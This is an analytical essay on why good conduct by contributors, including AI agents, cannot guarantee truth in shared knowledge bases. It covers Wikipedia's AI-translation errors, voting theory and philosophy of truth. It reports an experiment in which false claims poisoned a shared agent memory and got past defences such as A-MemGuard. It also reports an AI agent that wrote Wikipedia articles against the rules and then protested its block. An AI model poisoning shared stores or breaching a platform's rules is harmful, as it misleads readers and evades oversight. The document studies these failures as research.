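# Conduct rules and accuracy: why good behaviour by agents cannot guarantee what a shared knowledge base gets right

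## What is a conduct rule, and what is a check against the facts?

A shared knowledge base is a store of claims that many contributors write to and many readers or programs rely on. Wikipedia is the best-known example, and the scientific literature is a much older one. In some newer ones, AI agents (programs built on language models that act with little supervision) record what they find for other agents to use. Nobody can read everything that goes into such a store, so the people who run it rely heavily on rules about how contributors behave, such as being civil, citing a source, waiting for the review period to end, and voting without looking at anyone else's vote. Anyone can see whether a contributor has followed these rules, whereas checking a claim about an old French family may take a day in a library. But a contributor can follow every rule and still write something false.

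A draft Wikipedia article on the La Bourdonnaye family, described in 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, came close to doing this. The draft came from the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models. It cited a book and a page number for the family's origin, as a well-behaved contributor would. But when Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, looked up the page, it did not mention the family.

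Lebleu's search did not settle where the family came from, since the account may have been right and only the footnote wrong. Now suppose that the account is false and that an AI agent wrote the passage by itself. The agent was polite, formatted the citation correctly, waited out the review period and answered questions about its edit. It has broken no rule that anyone could enforce just by watching it.

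### From tone to tests

A *conduct rule* is a rule for which we can tell whether contributors followed it from their behaviour alone, without finding out whether the claim is true. To recognise one, we can imagine a second version of the draft that puts the family's origin in a different century but changes nothing else. If the person applying the rule would have to reach the same verdict on both versions, it is a conduct rule.

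*Ground-truth verification* means testing a claim with a procedure whose result depends on whether the claim is true, such as a measurement, a program run or a computer's check of a proof. A *source check* means opening the cited source to see whether it supports the claim. A source check can distinguish the two versions of the draft, but it compares the claim only with a book, which may be wrong.

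The common safeguards run from those furthest from the facts to those nearest:

| Safeguard | What someone applying it looks at | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | How contributors speak to one another | A ban on personal attacks |
| Procedure | The order and timing of their actions | A limit on how often an editor may undo others' changes; a review period |
| Sourcing | Whether a citation accompanies the claim | No new paragraph without a footnote |
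| Independence of votes | Whether reviewers voted without seeing each other's answers | Hidden ballots |
| Source check | What the cited source contains | Lebleu's search for the page |
| Test against the world | A result that depends on whether the claim is true | Repeating a measurement |

Hidden ballots are surprisingly high in this table. They regulate behaviour by stopping reviewers from copying one another, but reviewers who learned from the same material can still make the same mistake, and no one can tell from the ballots whether they have.

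Sourcing is harder to classify because "cite your sources" can mean several things. It may require only a footnote, which a program can detect. It may require that the source exist, which takes a catalogue search to confirm. Or it may require that the source support the claim, which somebody has to check by reading it. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires support. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) explains that a reader who clicks through to the source should find the claim there. But if editors check only for a footnote, the policy ensures only that there is one.

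These readings can give very different results, as Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains new Wikipedia editors, found in the summer of 2025. Its staff ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through a detector of AI-written text and spent a month reading the 178 that were flagged. They expected invented sources, but *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, which Wiki Education published in January 2026, reports that only 7 per cent of the flagged articles had any. More than two thirds failed the source check because a plausible sentence cited a real and relevant source that did not contain the information. Most of the edits that staff reverted had looked acceptable on a quick read. The sample is weak evidence about Wikipedia as a whole, because a detector selected it. But counting footnotes, or even searching a catalogue for the sources, would have missed these failures. As Wiki Education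 points out, a claim that fails the source check may still be true.

Researchers seem to skip even the catalogue search that would show whether a cited work exists quite often. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 references to non-existent works in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

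A conduct rule can also concern the kind of source a claim comes from. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of six AI agents that wrote to a common memory, and compared rules for deciding which claims to admit. None of the rules used information about whether a claim was true. The most successful rule admitted a claim only if it came with fresh support from a source labelled authoritative and nothing contradicted it. A separate model then answered questions from the memory alone. It gave the false answer in 6 to 9 per cent of cases under this rule, against 22 to 47 per cent under the other rules that left enough in memory for it to answer. The rule requires nobody to test a claim, but it depends on whoever declares the labels being honest and competent. No practicable rule in the experiment reliably kept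 out false claims in all three forms the researchers tried: copied word for word, reworded, and reworded with an "authoritative" label.

In the same experiment, Li and colleagues also tested a component of A-MemGuard, a published defence for agent memories. The component compares a new claim with the sources it cites and with related beliefs already in the store. It let through 82 to 100 per cent of the false claims, depending on the language model, and it accepted false claims that their cited sources supported.

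Some rules combine a conduct rule with a check against the facts. After the problems with the translations, Wikipedia's editors decided that a translator from the Open Knowledge Association who receives four warnings in six months for content that fails verification will be blocked if it happens again. The block depends on the translator's record, but an editor has to check a source before properly issuing a warning.

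Conduct rules can also shut out contributions that nobody has shown to be false. In March 2026 an AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several Wikipedia articles, disclosed that it was an AI when editors asked about its writing, and promised to verify its own sources. Editors still blocked it because the rules forbade using AI to write new articles from scratch, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. The agent then complained, citing Wikipedia's civility policy. Later that month the English Wikipedia adopted a broader ban. The stated reason, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook*, is that text from language models "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies". The ban thus uses the text's origin as a *proxy*, something people observe in place of what they care about. It may well be a good proxy, given what Wiki Education found. But the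 ban exempts AI-assisted translation, which is how the La Bourdonnaye footnote got into a draft.

### Precision and recall

Two numbers measure how well a safeguard works. *Precision* is the share of accepted claims that are correct (or good enough, where a study grades quality). *Recall* is the share of correct claims that are accepted. Suppose agents propose 100 claims, 80 of them true, and reviewers accept 75, 60 of them true. Precision is then 60/75, or 80 per cent, and recall is 60/80, or 75 per cent.

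The reviewers made the store smaller without improving its precision. If they had accepted all 100 claims, precision would still have been 80 per cent, and recall would have been 100 per cent. Precision did not improve because they accepted three quarters of the true claims and three quarters of the false ones. A safeguard improves precision only if it accepts a larger share of the true claims than of the false ones. Suppose the reviewers open the sources or run some tests, and accept the same 60 true claims but only 3 false ones. Recall stays at 75 per cent and precision rises to 60/63, about 95 per cent.

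Real rules can fail this test. When the agents ran on the language model Llama, the source-label rule that Li and colleagues tested admitted 13.3 per cent of the true claims and 13.7 per cent of the false ones. It did much better with the other three models. With Qwen, for instance, it admitted 48 per cent of the true claims and 16 per cent of the false ones. Rules that required independent support for a claim did worse than the idle reviewers in the example, admitting 12 to 31 per cent of the false claims across the four models and only 5 to 13 per cent of the true ones. Agents repeat true claims as well as false ones, so a rule that rejects apparent copies excludes both.

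### Honest agents and truthful agents

It is natural to think that false entries come from bad faith, and that a community which keeps out liars will mostly keep out falsehoods. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, take this idea apart with three definitions. For every statement S:

- an agent is *honest* if, whenever it states S, it believes S;
- an agent is *undeluded* if, whenever it believes S, S is true;
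- an agent is *truthful* if, whenever it states S, S is true.

An agent that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it believes whatever it states and whatever it believes is true. An honest agent with false beliefs may state falsehoods. Because every agent is sometimes wrong in practice, Evans and colleagues also call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods. An agent that never says anything meets the definitions of honest, undeluded and truthful, so they want systems to be willing to answer as well as right when they do. These two aims closely resemble recall and precision.

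Rules against lying and bad faith concern honesty. Evans and colleagues argue that enforcing honesty alone would not be enough for AI systems, and two of their reasons also apply to shared knowledge bases. First, a company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat something her colleagues know to be false, so the company misleads the public even though she has not lied. A claim that passes through several agents on its way into a knowledge base can go wrong in the same way. Second, if training rewards a system both for saying something false and for being honest, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Evans and colleagues would rather judge an AI system's statements against the facts, partly because it is so hard to say what such a system believes.

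A language model can be honest without being truthful when it hallucinates, that is, when it fluently produces false content without intending to deceive. In the simplest case, the model has learned something false and states it the same way it states everything else. To the extent that it can be said to have beliefs, it is honestly stating a false one.

Some cases are less simple. Stack Overflow's *What can 500 years of journalism teach developers about AI trustworthiness* (2026) reports research from 2025 in which models that knew the correct answer still gave a different one, and with more certainty than when they were right. By the definitions above, such a model is arguably not honest either, although nobody meant to deceive anyone. Someone who watches only conduct cannot tell these cases from each other, or from a correct contribution. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) proposes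 rules for knowledge bases run by AI agents and accepts that the rules cannot detect a hallucination, because the agent that contributes it has behaved in a "procedurally correct" way.

### What kind of procedure is this?

How serious that limit is depends on what we can expect from a procedure. In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999), writing about justice rather than knowledge, distinguishes procedures by whether there is a separate standard for the right outcome and whether the procedure is sure to meet it.

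Rawls's example of *perfect* procedural justice is dividing a cake. The standard is equal slices, and everyone will get one if the person who cuts must take the last slice. A criminal trial is an example of *imperfect* procedural justice. The standard is that the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the crime, but a court can follow every rule of evidence and still convict an innocent man. Gambling is an example of *pure* procedural justice. If people freely make a series of fair bets, whatever each of them holds at the end is fair, and there is no separate standard for judging it wrong.

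A knowledge base's factual claims are like the trial's verdict, in that following the procedure does not guarantee that they are correct. A vote among editors cannot change where the La Bourdonnaye family came from. Some editorial decisions are more like the bets, such as which of two accepted spellings to use or whether a village gets its own article. In those cases, any result of a fair procedure is correct if the procedure was properly followed. Johnson stretches this category rather far when he writes that quality in a working knowledge base is "an emergent property of the curation process itself". That may be true of emphasis or relevance, but if it were true of dates and measurements, surviving the vote would be enough to make a hallucination a good entry.

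A library of formal mathematics comes close to working like the cake if it admits only proofs that a checking program accepts. The assurance comes entirely from the checker, which is ground-truth verification, however the contributors behave. The cake rule also works because the person with the knife can see how big the slices are. An agent that cannot tell its hallucinations from its knowledge can't see its errors in this way, so making it bear the consequences of them will not by itself make it more accurate.

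The general claim about knowledge bases appears in Johnson's scoping review, *From Edit Wars to Agent Consensus* (May 2026). A scoping review maps a body of research without pooling measurements. Johnson screened 160 papers to see which defences from platforms such as Wikipedia, Reddit and Stack Overflow would still work when the contributors are AI agents. His central finding is that conduct-based governance alone cannot deal with *hallucination debt*, the false content that builds up in a knowledge base when nobody consults anything outside it.

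The modest claim is that good conduct cannot guarantee true content, and the argument for it rests largely on logic. *From Edit Wars to Agent Consensus* also makes a more ambitious claim, predicting that without external verification a system "will accumulate false knowledge", however sophisticated its behaviour. Whether that happens depends on how fast false entries arrive and how often somebody happens to remove them, and a survey of the literature cannot supply those rates.

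The experiment on shared agent memory indicates that a false entry is rarely rejected once it has been stored. When the memory held a false belief and nothing that contradicted it, the model that answered from the memory repeated the falsehood in 97 to 99 per cent of cases. Li and colleagues had invented all the scenarios, so the model had no other source for the answers.

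## Why can no conduct rule guarantee true content?

Suppose an AI agent writes in a shared knowledge base that a program's save command replaces the old file without asking. The agent cites the manual, formats the entry properly and waits out the review period. The entry may be true, or the developers may have added a warning without updating the manual. The agent would read the same manual and behave in exactly the same way in either case, so a reviewer who looks only at its behaviour can't tell whether the entry is true.

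The general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The verdict under a conduct rule depends only on the record of behaviour, meaning what contributors wrote, what they cited, when they acted and how they voted.
2. For many claims, the same record can arise whether the claim is true or false.
3. So for those claims the verdict is the same in both cases. A rule that ever admits such a claim can admit a false one.

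Making the rule more elaborate does not help. A community could compute reputation scores from ten years of edits, weight everyone's votes by them, and give the whole log to a language model for a final decision. These steps all use the same record, and the same record always gives the same output (or, if the rule involves chance, the same probability of acceptance). To this extent, *From Edit Wars to Agent Consensus* is right that behavioural sophistication cannot replace outside verification.

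The second premise is limited to "many" claims because some, such as "Three editors have approved this page", are about the record itself, and the record determines whether they are true. To reject the premise for ordinary claims, we would have to believe that a false claim always leaves some trace in how its author behaves. Liars may sometimes leave such traces, but the agent with the outdated manual isn't lying and has no more reason to behave oddly than if the manual were right.

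There are two ways to get a guarantee. One is to reject every claim whose record could also have arisen if the claim were false. This would keep out every false claim of this kind, but also every true one, so recall for these claims would be zero. The other is to add to the record an observation that depends on whether the claim is true. Here, someone can run the save command on a file she doesn't mind losing. Opening the manual would not be enough, because its text is the same whether or not the claim is true. Running the command is ground-truth verification, and a rule that relies on the result is no longer a pure conduct rule.

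### What good conduct is worth as evidence

Good conduct may still make a claim more likely to be true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, tells us by how much:

odds of truth after seeing good conduct = odds before × P(good conduct if true) / P(good conduct if false)

The two probabilities are the share of true claims that come with good conduct and the share of false claims that do. Seeing good conduct multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the ratio of the first share to the second. Suppose 90 per cent of proposed claims are true, which is odds of 9 to 1. If true and false claims come with good conduct equally often, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 90 per cent. If true claims come with good conduct three times as often, the odds rise to 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent. The ratio can also be below 1, for example if people with something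 to hide take more trouble over their footnotes. A neat footnote then makes a claim less likely to be true.

The experiment on shared agent memory by Li and colleagues gives values for this ratio. For their source-label rule, it was exactly 3 when the agents ran on Qwen and slightly below 1 when they ran on Llama. So if 90 per cent of the proposals in a store were true, knowing that a proposal had passed the rule would raise our confidence in it to 96 per cent with Qwen but lower it to just under 90 per cent with Llama.

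How likely a rule-following claim is to be true also depends heavily on how many of the proposed claims are true to begin with. If only one in ten is true, a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability to 25 per cent, so most claims that follow the conduct rules are still false.

Certainty would require the bottom of the fraction to be zero, meaning that no false claim ever comes with good conduct, which contradicts the second premise. Even getting close to certainty requires a high ratio. Going from 90 to 99 per cent takes a ratio of 11, and going from 90 to 99.9 per cent takes 111. Adding more rules can raise the ratio, and three signs with a ratio of 3 each would multiply to 27, but only if each sign adds information that the others don't. When one set of instructions makes a language model polite, patient and tidy with its citations, seeing all three tells us little more than seeing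 one.

### Can a rule simply require truth?

If everyone obeyed the rule "state only truths", the knowledge base would contain no errors. But a reviewer cannot tell whether the agent broke this rule without knowing what the save command does. The rule is therefore not a conduct rule as defined here, and nobody can enforce it without checking the facts. Without checking, people can try to enforce a weaker rule, such as "state only what you believe", but the agent with the outdated manual may satisfy that.

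The rule "Test every claim before you post it" is a harder case, because it does describe something contributors do. If reviewers can see the test's output and have good reason to think it is genuine, the record includes an observation that depends on the truth, and the rule includes verification. If they see only the agent's statement that it ran the test, the second premise still applies, since an agent can write "tested, works" without having run anything. TomWikiAssist, the agent that Wikipedia's editors blocked, made a statement of this kind when it promised to verify its own sources.

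A defender of conduct rules could also settle for a high probability of truth instead of a guarantee. The jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet seems to offer this. If each voter on a yes-or-no question is right more than half the time and errs independently of the others, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. With 101 such voters, each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Hidden ballots can help keep the voters independent, so a conduct rule appears to make a correct majority almost certain.

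But if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 98 per cent of the time, and we cannot tell from the ballots which kind of voters we have. We would expect repeated votes to split roughly 60 to 40 whether each voter is right 60 per cent of the time or 40 per cent of the time. To tell the two apart, we need outside evidence, such as from checking some of the votes against known answers.

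David Estlund's *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority* (1997) raises a related doubt about moral questions in politics. A voter who thinks the majority got something wrong can conclude that the other voters were, on average, worse than chance. Estlund argues that she has no firmer basis for believing in the competence the theorem requires than for her own judgment that the outcome is mistaken. Factual questions are easier because we can often check some of the answers to see how good the voters are, but this again relies on verification.

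### Does good discussion make a claim true?

The argument so far relies on the assumption that people can discuss a claim properly, agree on it and still be wrong. Some philosophers may seem to deny this because they have tied truth, or at least knowledge, closely to good inquiry.

The American philosopher Charles Peirce, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". He meant the agreement people would reach if they carried investigation far enough, which may differ from any agreement they actually reach, so a community that follows the rules of inquiry can still be wrong. Human perversity, he concedes, might even cause everyone to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasts, and that would not make it true. According to Atkins (2018), in *Peirce on Truth as the Predestinate Opinion*,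 Peirce later described truth more conditionally, as what people would believe if they could work out the right method of inquiry.

Peirce also thought that discussion was not enough. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), he compares four ways of settling opinion: clinging to what you already think, deferring to authority, adopting whatever seems agreeable to reason, and science. People who use the third method talk freely and look at matters "in different lights", which sounds much like a well-run discussion page. Peirce thought this far more respectable than deferring to authority, but said it turned inquiry into something like the development of taste. Plato, for example, found it reasonable that the distances between the heavenly spheres should be in the same proportions as the lengths of strings that make harmonious chords. People could discuss that idea politely for centuries without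 learning the actual distances. Peirce wanted beliefs to depend on "something upon which our thinking has no effect". In the 1872 manuscript *Of Reality*, he makes the same demand in another way, saying that no correct argument can reveal a wholly new fact without new evidence.

A follower of Peirce could answer that "keep observing and reasoning" is a rule of conduct that eventually leads to the truth. It may, although Peirce himself calls this a hope. But the facts come from the observing, and a rule that only eventually leads to the truth is little help to somebody who is about to save a file.

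### Habermas changes his mind

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas once held a view that contradicts the argument. Under the consensus theory of truth he set out in 1973, a statement is true if and only if people could justify it in a discussion held under ideal conditions. Those conditions are largely about conduct. They include equal chances to take part and to offer interpretations and justifications, according to a University of Groningen teaching text, *Habermas' consensus theory of truth*. If this theory is right, no false claim could survive an ideal discussion, and rules that produced such a discussion would guarantee truth.

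In practice we could not use such a guarantee, because nobody can tell from the transcript of a real discussion whether it was ideal. The one person with a decisive objection may never have heard about the discussion. The theory itself also has a problem. If a group discusses the save command sincerely and with equal chances to speak, and everyone has read the manual, they will probably agree on the wrong answer. Habermas's defender would reply that the discussion was not ideal, since the group lacked relevant information and somebody should have run the command. That seems right to me as a description of a good discussion, but it means that the ideal conditions already include ground-truth verification.

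Habermas himself came to reject the idea that truth is whatever ideal discussion would justify. Albrecht Wellmer had objected that beliefs justifiable only in an idealised discussion are not knowledge that humans can have, and Ueda (2020), in *Kantian Pragmatism and the Habermasian Anti-Deflationist Account of Truth*, reports that Habermas accepted the point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he also came to think that the term "ideal speech situation" wrongly suggested a condition that real discussions must meet. Habermas (2002), in *Verdad y justificación*, the Spanish edition of his 1999 book *Truth and Justification*, writes that he now separates the truth of a statement much more clearly from its rational assertability, even under nearly ideal conditions.

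Scholars disagree about how much of the old theory is left. Galán Vélez (2014), in *Verdad pragmática y verdad consensual en Habermas*, holds that Habermas abandoned it. Ueda thinks Habermas revised it, and proposes a version in which a statement is true only if people actually agree that it is justified and their agreement reliably captures the objective world. On either reading, the conflict with the argument disappears, because we cannot tell from people's conduct whether their agreement reliably captures the world.

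### Longino's rules for criticism

Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, makes a more modest claim for discussion. She wants to know when a scientific community's consensus deserves to count as knowledge. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), gives four conditions:

- there are publicly recognised forums for criticising evidence, methods and assumptions;
- the community's beliefs change over time in response to criticism;
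- critics can appeal to publicly recognised standards;
- intellectual authority is equal, so that nobody reaches consensus by using power or shutting out dissenters.

We can judge largely from behaviour whether a community meets Longino's four conditions, though it is easier to see that its beliefs have changed than that they have improved. But Longino does not intend these conditions to replace evidence. In her view, which she calls contextual empiricism, observations and experiments are the "least defeasible grounds" for assessing a theory.

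Longino's best reply to the argument is that verification needs criticism too. Data alone do not determine which hypothesis they support, and people connect the two with background assumptions that they may not notice. Suppose someone runs the save command and the old file disappears without a warning. This confirms the entry only if the person ran the current version of the program. If everyone on the team has the old version installed, repeating the test will give the same misleading result. An outsider who asks which version they used does more for accuracy than another run would. So a test guarantees a claim only to the extent that the assumptions behind the test are right. Longino's conditions make it more likely that somebody will question those assumptions, but they do not ensure that anybody will ask the right question.

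In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, the political philosopher Fabienne Peter (2008) gives a more radical reading of Longino's later book *The Fate of Knowledge*. On this reading, knowledge depends entirely on the process that produced it, with no appeal to an independent truth. A community could then "know" that the command gives no warning while users of the new version see one. People can use the word this way, but readers who rely on the entry would still lose their files, or at least be surprised.

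### Fair decisions and true ones

Peter's own theory is about which democratic decisions are legitimate, meaning binding on the people who live under them. She argues that a decision is legitimate if it results from a process that is fair both politically and in how it treats people's knowledge and arguments, even if it doesn't match a correct answer that exists independently of the process. One of her reasons is that citizens reasonably disagree about what is valuable, and that respecting them means letting them take part in the choice.

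This does not contradict the argument, because a legitimate decision is not the same as a true statement. Peter's theory fits the editorial decisions that resemble Rawls's fair bets, but it fits factual claims badly, because the save command has the same effect whatever people's values are. But she makes a good point about dissent. If we treat every disagreement as a contest between the correct view and a mistake, we may stop listening to the losing side too early. Persistent critics can show that everyone has misunderstood the problem. That is a strong reason to have rules that protect them, even though they may be wrong too.

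Estlund thinks that fairness alone is not enough even in politics. If two people want different things, he points out, nothing could be fairer than flipping a coin. Another fair procedure would be to let everyone discuss a question and then choose at random among the answers that still had some support. Most of us would object to settling an important question in these ways, and he takes this to show that we also want a procedure to have some tendency to get the right answer. Anyone who defends discussion by saying that it favours the better reasons is already appealing to a standard outside the procedure, because calling reasons "better" assumes one.

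Peter replies that a coin flip leaves out what people learn from one another when they deliberate, including what the problem is and what the options are. This is a fair defence of discussion, but what people learn from one another is useful for judging a factual claim only if some of them have evidence about it.

Estlund proposes that a democratic procedure should be fair and, among procedures that do better than chance, the best available at finding correct answers. He accepts that it will sometimes produce the wrong answer, and he thinks citizens should usually obey the result anyway, though they do not have to believe it is right. Similarly, an editor who has lost a vote about the save command can leave the agreed text in place for now, still think it is wrong, and run the command to check.

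## How can honest, careful agents agree on something false?

Suppose that everyone who votes on the entry about the save command is honest, thinks carefully and answers 70 per cent of such questions correctly. By Condorcet's theorem, a large enough group of voters will almost never get the entry wrong if two premises hold. These voters satisfy the competence premise, because each is right more than half the time. They may not satisfy the independence premise, which requires that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely.

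If that holds too, the majority's accuracy rises quickly as voters are added. With five voters, the probabilities that exactly three, four or five are right are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right with probability of about 0.84. With eleven voters, that probability is 0.92. The votes are like tosses of a coin weighted towards the right answer, and in a long run of tosses, most will rarely land on the wrong one.

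Careful people can easily break the independence premise without noticing.

### A mistake that everyone shares

Suppose that on half of the questions all the voters rely on the same manual, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and therefore all vote the same way. On the other half, each voter has separate evidence. Each of them is still right 70 per cent of the time, but adding voters now helps with only half of the questions:

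| Voters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one shared source half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | just under 85% |

However many people vote, this group's accuracy cannot exceed 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85. More generally, if the voters share a source on a fraction c of the questions and the source is right with probability p, the limit is 1 − c(1 − p). With p = 0.7, sharing a source on one question in ten limits the group to 97 per cent.

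In this example, we should trust a unanimous vote less than a divided one. When all eleven voters agree, they have almost certainly read the same manual, and they are right only about 71 per cent of the time. Any disagreement means they used separate evidence, and the majority is then right 92 per cent of the time.

Hidden ballots would not change any of these figures, because they do not remove what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls common causes. The voters may have heard the same lying witness, learned the same faulty method, or sat in the same hot and noisy room. AI agents that run on one language model share most of what they learned, so Johnson does not treat their assessments as independent.

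Sorting questions by what the voters have in common does not save the theorem. If we already know that everyone has read the same outdated manual, we learn nothing new about the next voter from one voter's mistake, so their errors are independent again in the sense the theorem needs. But most voters are wrong on these questions. Suppose that four fifths of questions are straightforward and each voter gets 80 per cent of them right, while the remaining fifth are misleading and each voter gets only 30 per cent of those right. Each voter is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but on the misleading questions a majority vote of eleven is right only 8 per cent of the time, and that of a very large group is almost always wrong.

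Dietrich (2008) argues that this problem is general and that no single notion of probability justifies both of Condorcet's premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts the weaker conclusion that larger groups tend to do better than smaller ones, but rejects the idea that huge groups are even approximately infallible.

### Copying for good reasons

Reviewers with separate evidence can also reach the same wrong conclusion if they vote publicly, one after another. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how this happens even when everyone reasons perfectly, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Their model describes people deciding whether to adopt a behaviour, but it applies equally well to reviewers deciding whether to approve an entry.

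Suppose the entry is as likely to be true as false. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev vote on it in that order, followed by any number of other reviewers. Each reviewer has a private piece of evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time, and sees the earlier votes but not the evidence behind them. Everyone wants to be right, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced flips a coin.

1. Ana has nothing to go on but her own evidence, so she follows it.
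2. Ben can work out Ana's evidence from her vote. If his agrees with it, he votes as she did. If not, the two cancel out and he flips a coin.
3. If Ana and Ben voted differently, their votes cancel out and Chloe is in the position Ana was in. But suppose they both approved, and Chloe's own evidence is against the entry. Hers cancels Ana's, which leaves Ben's vote. After Ana's approval, Ben would approve 85 per cent of the time if the entry were true and 65 per cent of the time if it were false. So Chloe puts the probability that the entry is true at 0.85/(0.85 + 0.65), or about 57 per cent, and approves it.
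4. Dev realises that Chloe would have approved whatever her evidence was, so her vote tells him nothing. He is therefore in exactly her position and approves too, as does everyone after him.

From Chloe onwards, the reviewers are in an *informational cascade*, which means their votes no longer depend on their own evidence, so a thousand approvals contain no more information than the first two.

To find out how often a cascade is wrong, suppose the entry is false. Ana approves it if her evidence misleads her, which has probability 0.3. Ben then approves if his evidence misleads him too (0.3), or if it is right but the coin goes the wrong way (0.35). A wrong cascade therefore starts after two votes with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. By the same reasoning, a correct one starts with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. In the remaining 21 per cent of cases, the two votes cancel and the process begins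 again with the next pair. The share of cascades that are wrong is therefore 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 per cent. Cascades also start quickly, since the chance that ten reviewers vote without starting one is about 0.04 per cent.

So a queue of any length ends up right about 75 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than Ana alone and worse than three reviewers with hidden ballots. Yet everyone in the queue acted reasonably. Chloe followed Ana's and Ben's votes because they were evidence, and if she had followed her own evidence instead in that situation, she would have been right only 43 per cent of the time.

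Bikhchandani and his co-authors ask whether a good paper could become unpublishable because referees learn of earlier rejections. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper has some reason to think less of it, and a third referee who learns of two rejections has more reason to.

A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little more can break it. Suppose that after a thousand approvals one reviewer publishes her evidence against the entry, which is no better than anyone else's. The next reviewer whose own evidence is also against the entry will put the probability that the entry is true at about 36 per cent and reject it. If everyone had published their evidence as well as their votes, no cascade would have lasted, because a long enough run of contrary evidence would have changed people's minds.

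Very strong evidence can also end a cascade. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) notes that groups eventually reach the right answer if there is some chance that a member will get evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of earlier votes. Unlike another look at the manual, running the save command on the current version of the program could provide such evidence.

Laboratory experiments have largely confirmed the model's predictions for groups, according to Zollman's review, though very long cascades may behave differently. Individuals do not always follow the theory. Some rely on their own evidence when, under the theory, they should copy others, and this helps people who vote later by giving them something to learn from. But people also fail to discount votes cast late in a cascade, and in one experiment, evidence that should have been strong enough to break a cascade did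 not always break it.

Watching other people can combine information efficiently as well as block learning altogether, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. In the model, the harm comes from seeing votes without the reasons for them.

### Three consistent judges and an inconsistent court

So far the group has voted on one claim at a time. But entries in a knowledge base depend on one another, which creates a problem even if nobody copies anyone. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this problem with a court of three judges. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it.

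| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's three answers are consistent with one another, but the three majority verdicts are not, so if the court adopts them all, at least one must be false, whatever the defendant did. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*.

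The same thing can happen when editors vote separately on three pages. Most may agree that the program's current release is version 4, and most may agree that version 4 gives a warning before replacing a file, while most reject the claim that the current release does so. An AI agent that reads all three pages will find that they contradict each other, even though no editor holds all three views.

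A cleverer voting rule will not remove the problem entirely. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can satisfy all of the following conditions:

- it works for any combination of individually consistent opinions;
- it treats all the voters alike;
- it decides every proposition in the same way, looking only at the votes on that proposition;
- its results are complete (they settle every question), free of contradictions, and include whatever follows from them.

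In practice, groups avoid such contradictions by accepting a compromise. The court can vote only on the contract and the breach, then deduce whether the defendant is liable. In the example the defendant would be liable, but people may disagree about which propositions should count as premises. The court can also name one judge to decide when the verdicts conflict. Or it can require a supermajority, which must be more than two thirds for three linked propositions. With three judges, that means all of them must agree, and because they are not unanimous on any of the propositions, the court would decide nothing.

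All of these methods can make the court consistent, but none can ensure that its verdict is correct. If Judge 1 is right about everything, a court that votes on the premises will reach a consistent verdict against a man who committed no breach.

Johnson cites the dilemma as a reason for AI agents to exchange arguments before they vote. List and Pettit mention discussion as a possible way out if it brings people's views closer together in the right way, but they are not sure that it will. Discussion may also remove the contradiction by leading all three judges to make the same mistake, and their votes will then be less independent than before.

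### Researchers who give up too early

Besides voting, groups of scientists settle questions by deciding which ideas to keep testing, and sharing results can lead careful researchers to abandon a good idea too soon. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives an example in which four medical researchers compare a new treatment with an old one whose success rate they already know. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, so only the two more optimistic researchers try the new one.

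The new treatment is in fact better, but both trials go slightly against it. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so the chance of two such results here is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. When all four researchers hear about both results and update by Bayes' rule, even the most optimistic one's confidence that the new treatment is better drops from 0.66 to 0.46. They all go back to the old treatment, which gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her confidence would have dropped to 0.56 and she would have carried on with the new treatment.

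Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes in three arrangements, running each 10,000 times. Groups whose members all saw each other's results were the least likely to settle on the better treatment. Groups arranged in a ring, where each member saw only two neighbours' results, were the most reliable of the three but took much longer. In the ring, a run of bad luck discouraged only the few people who heard about it, and others kept testing.

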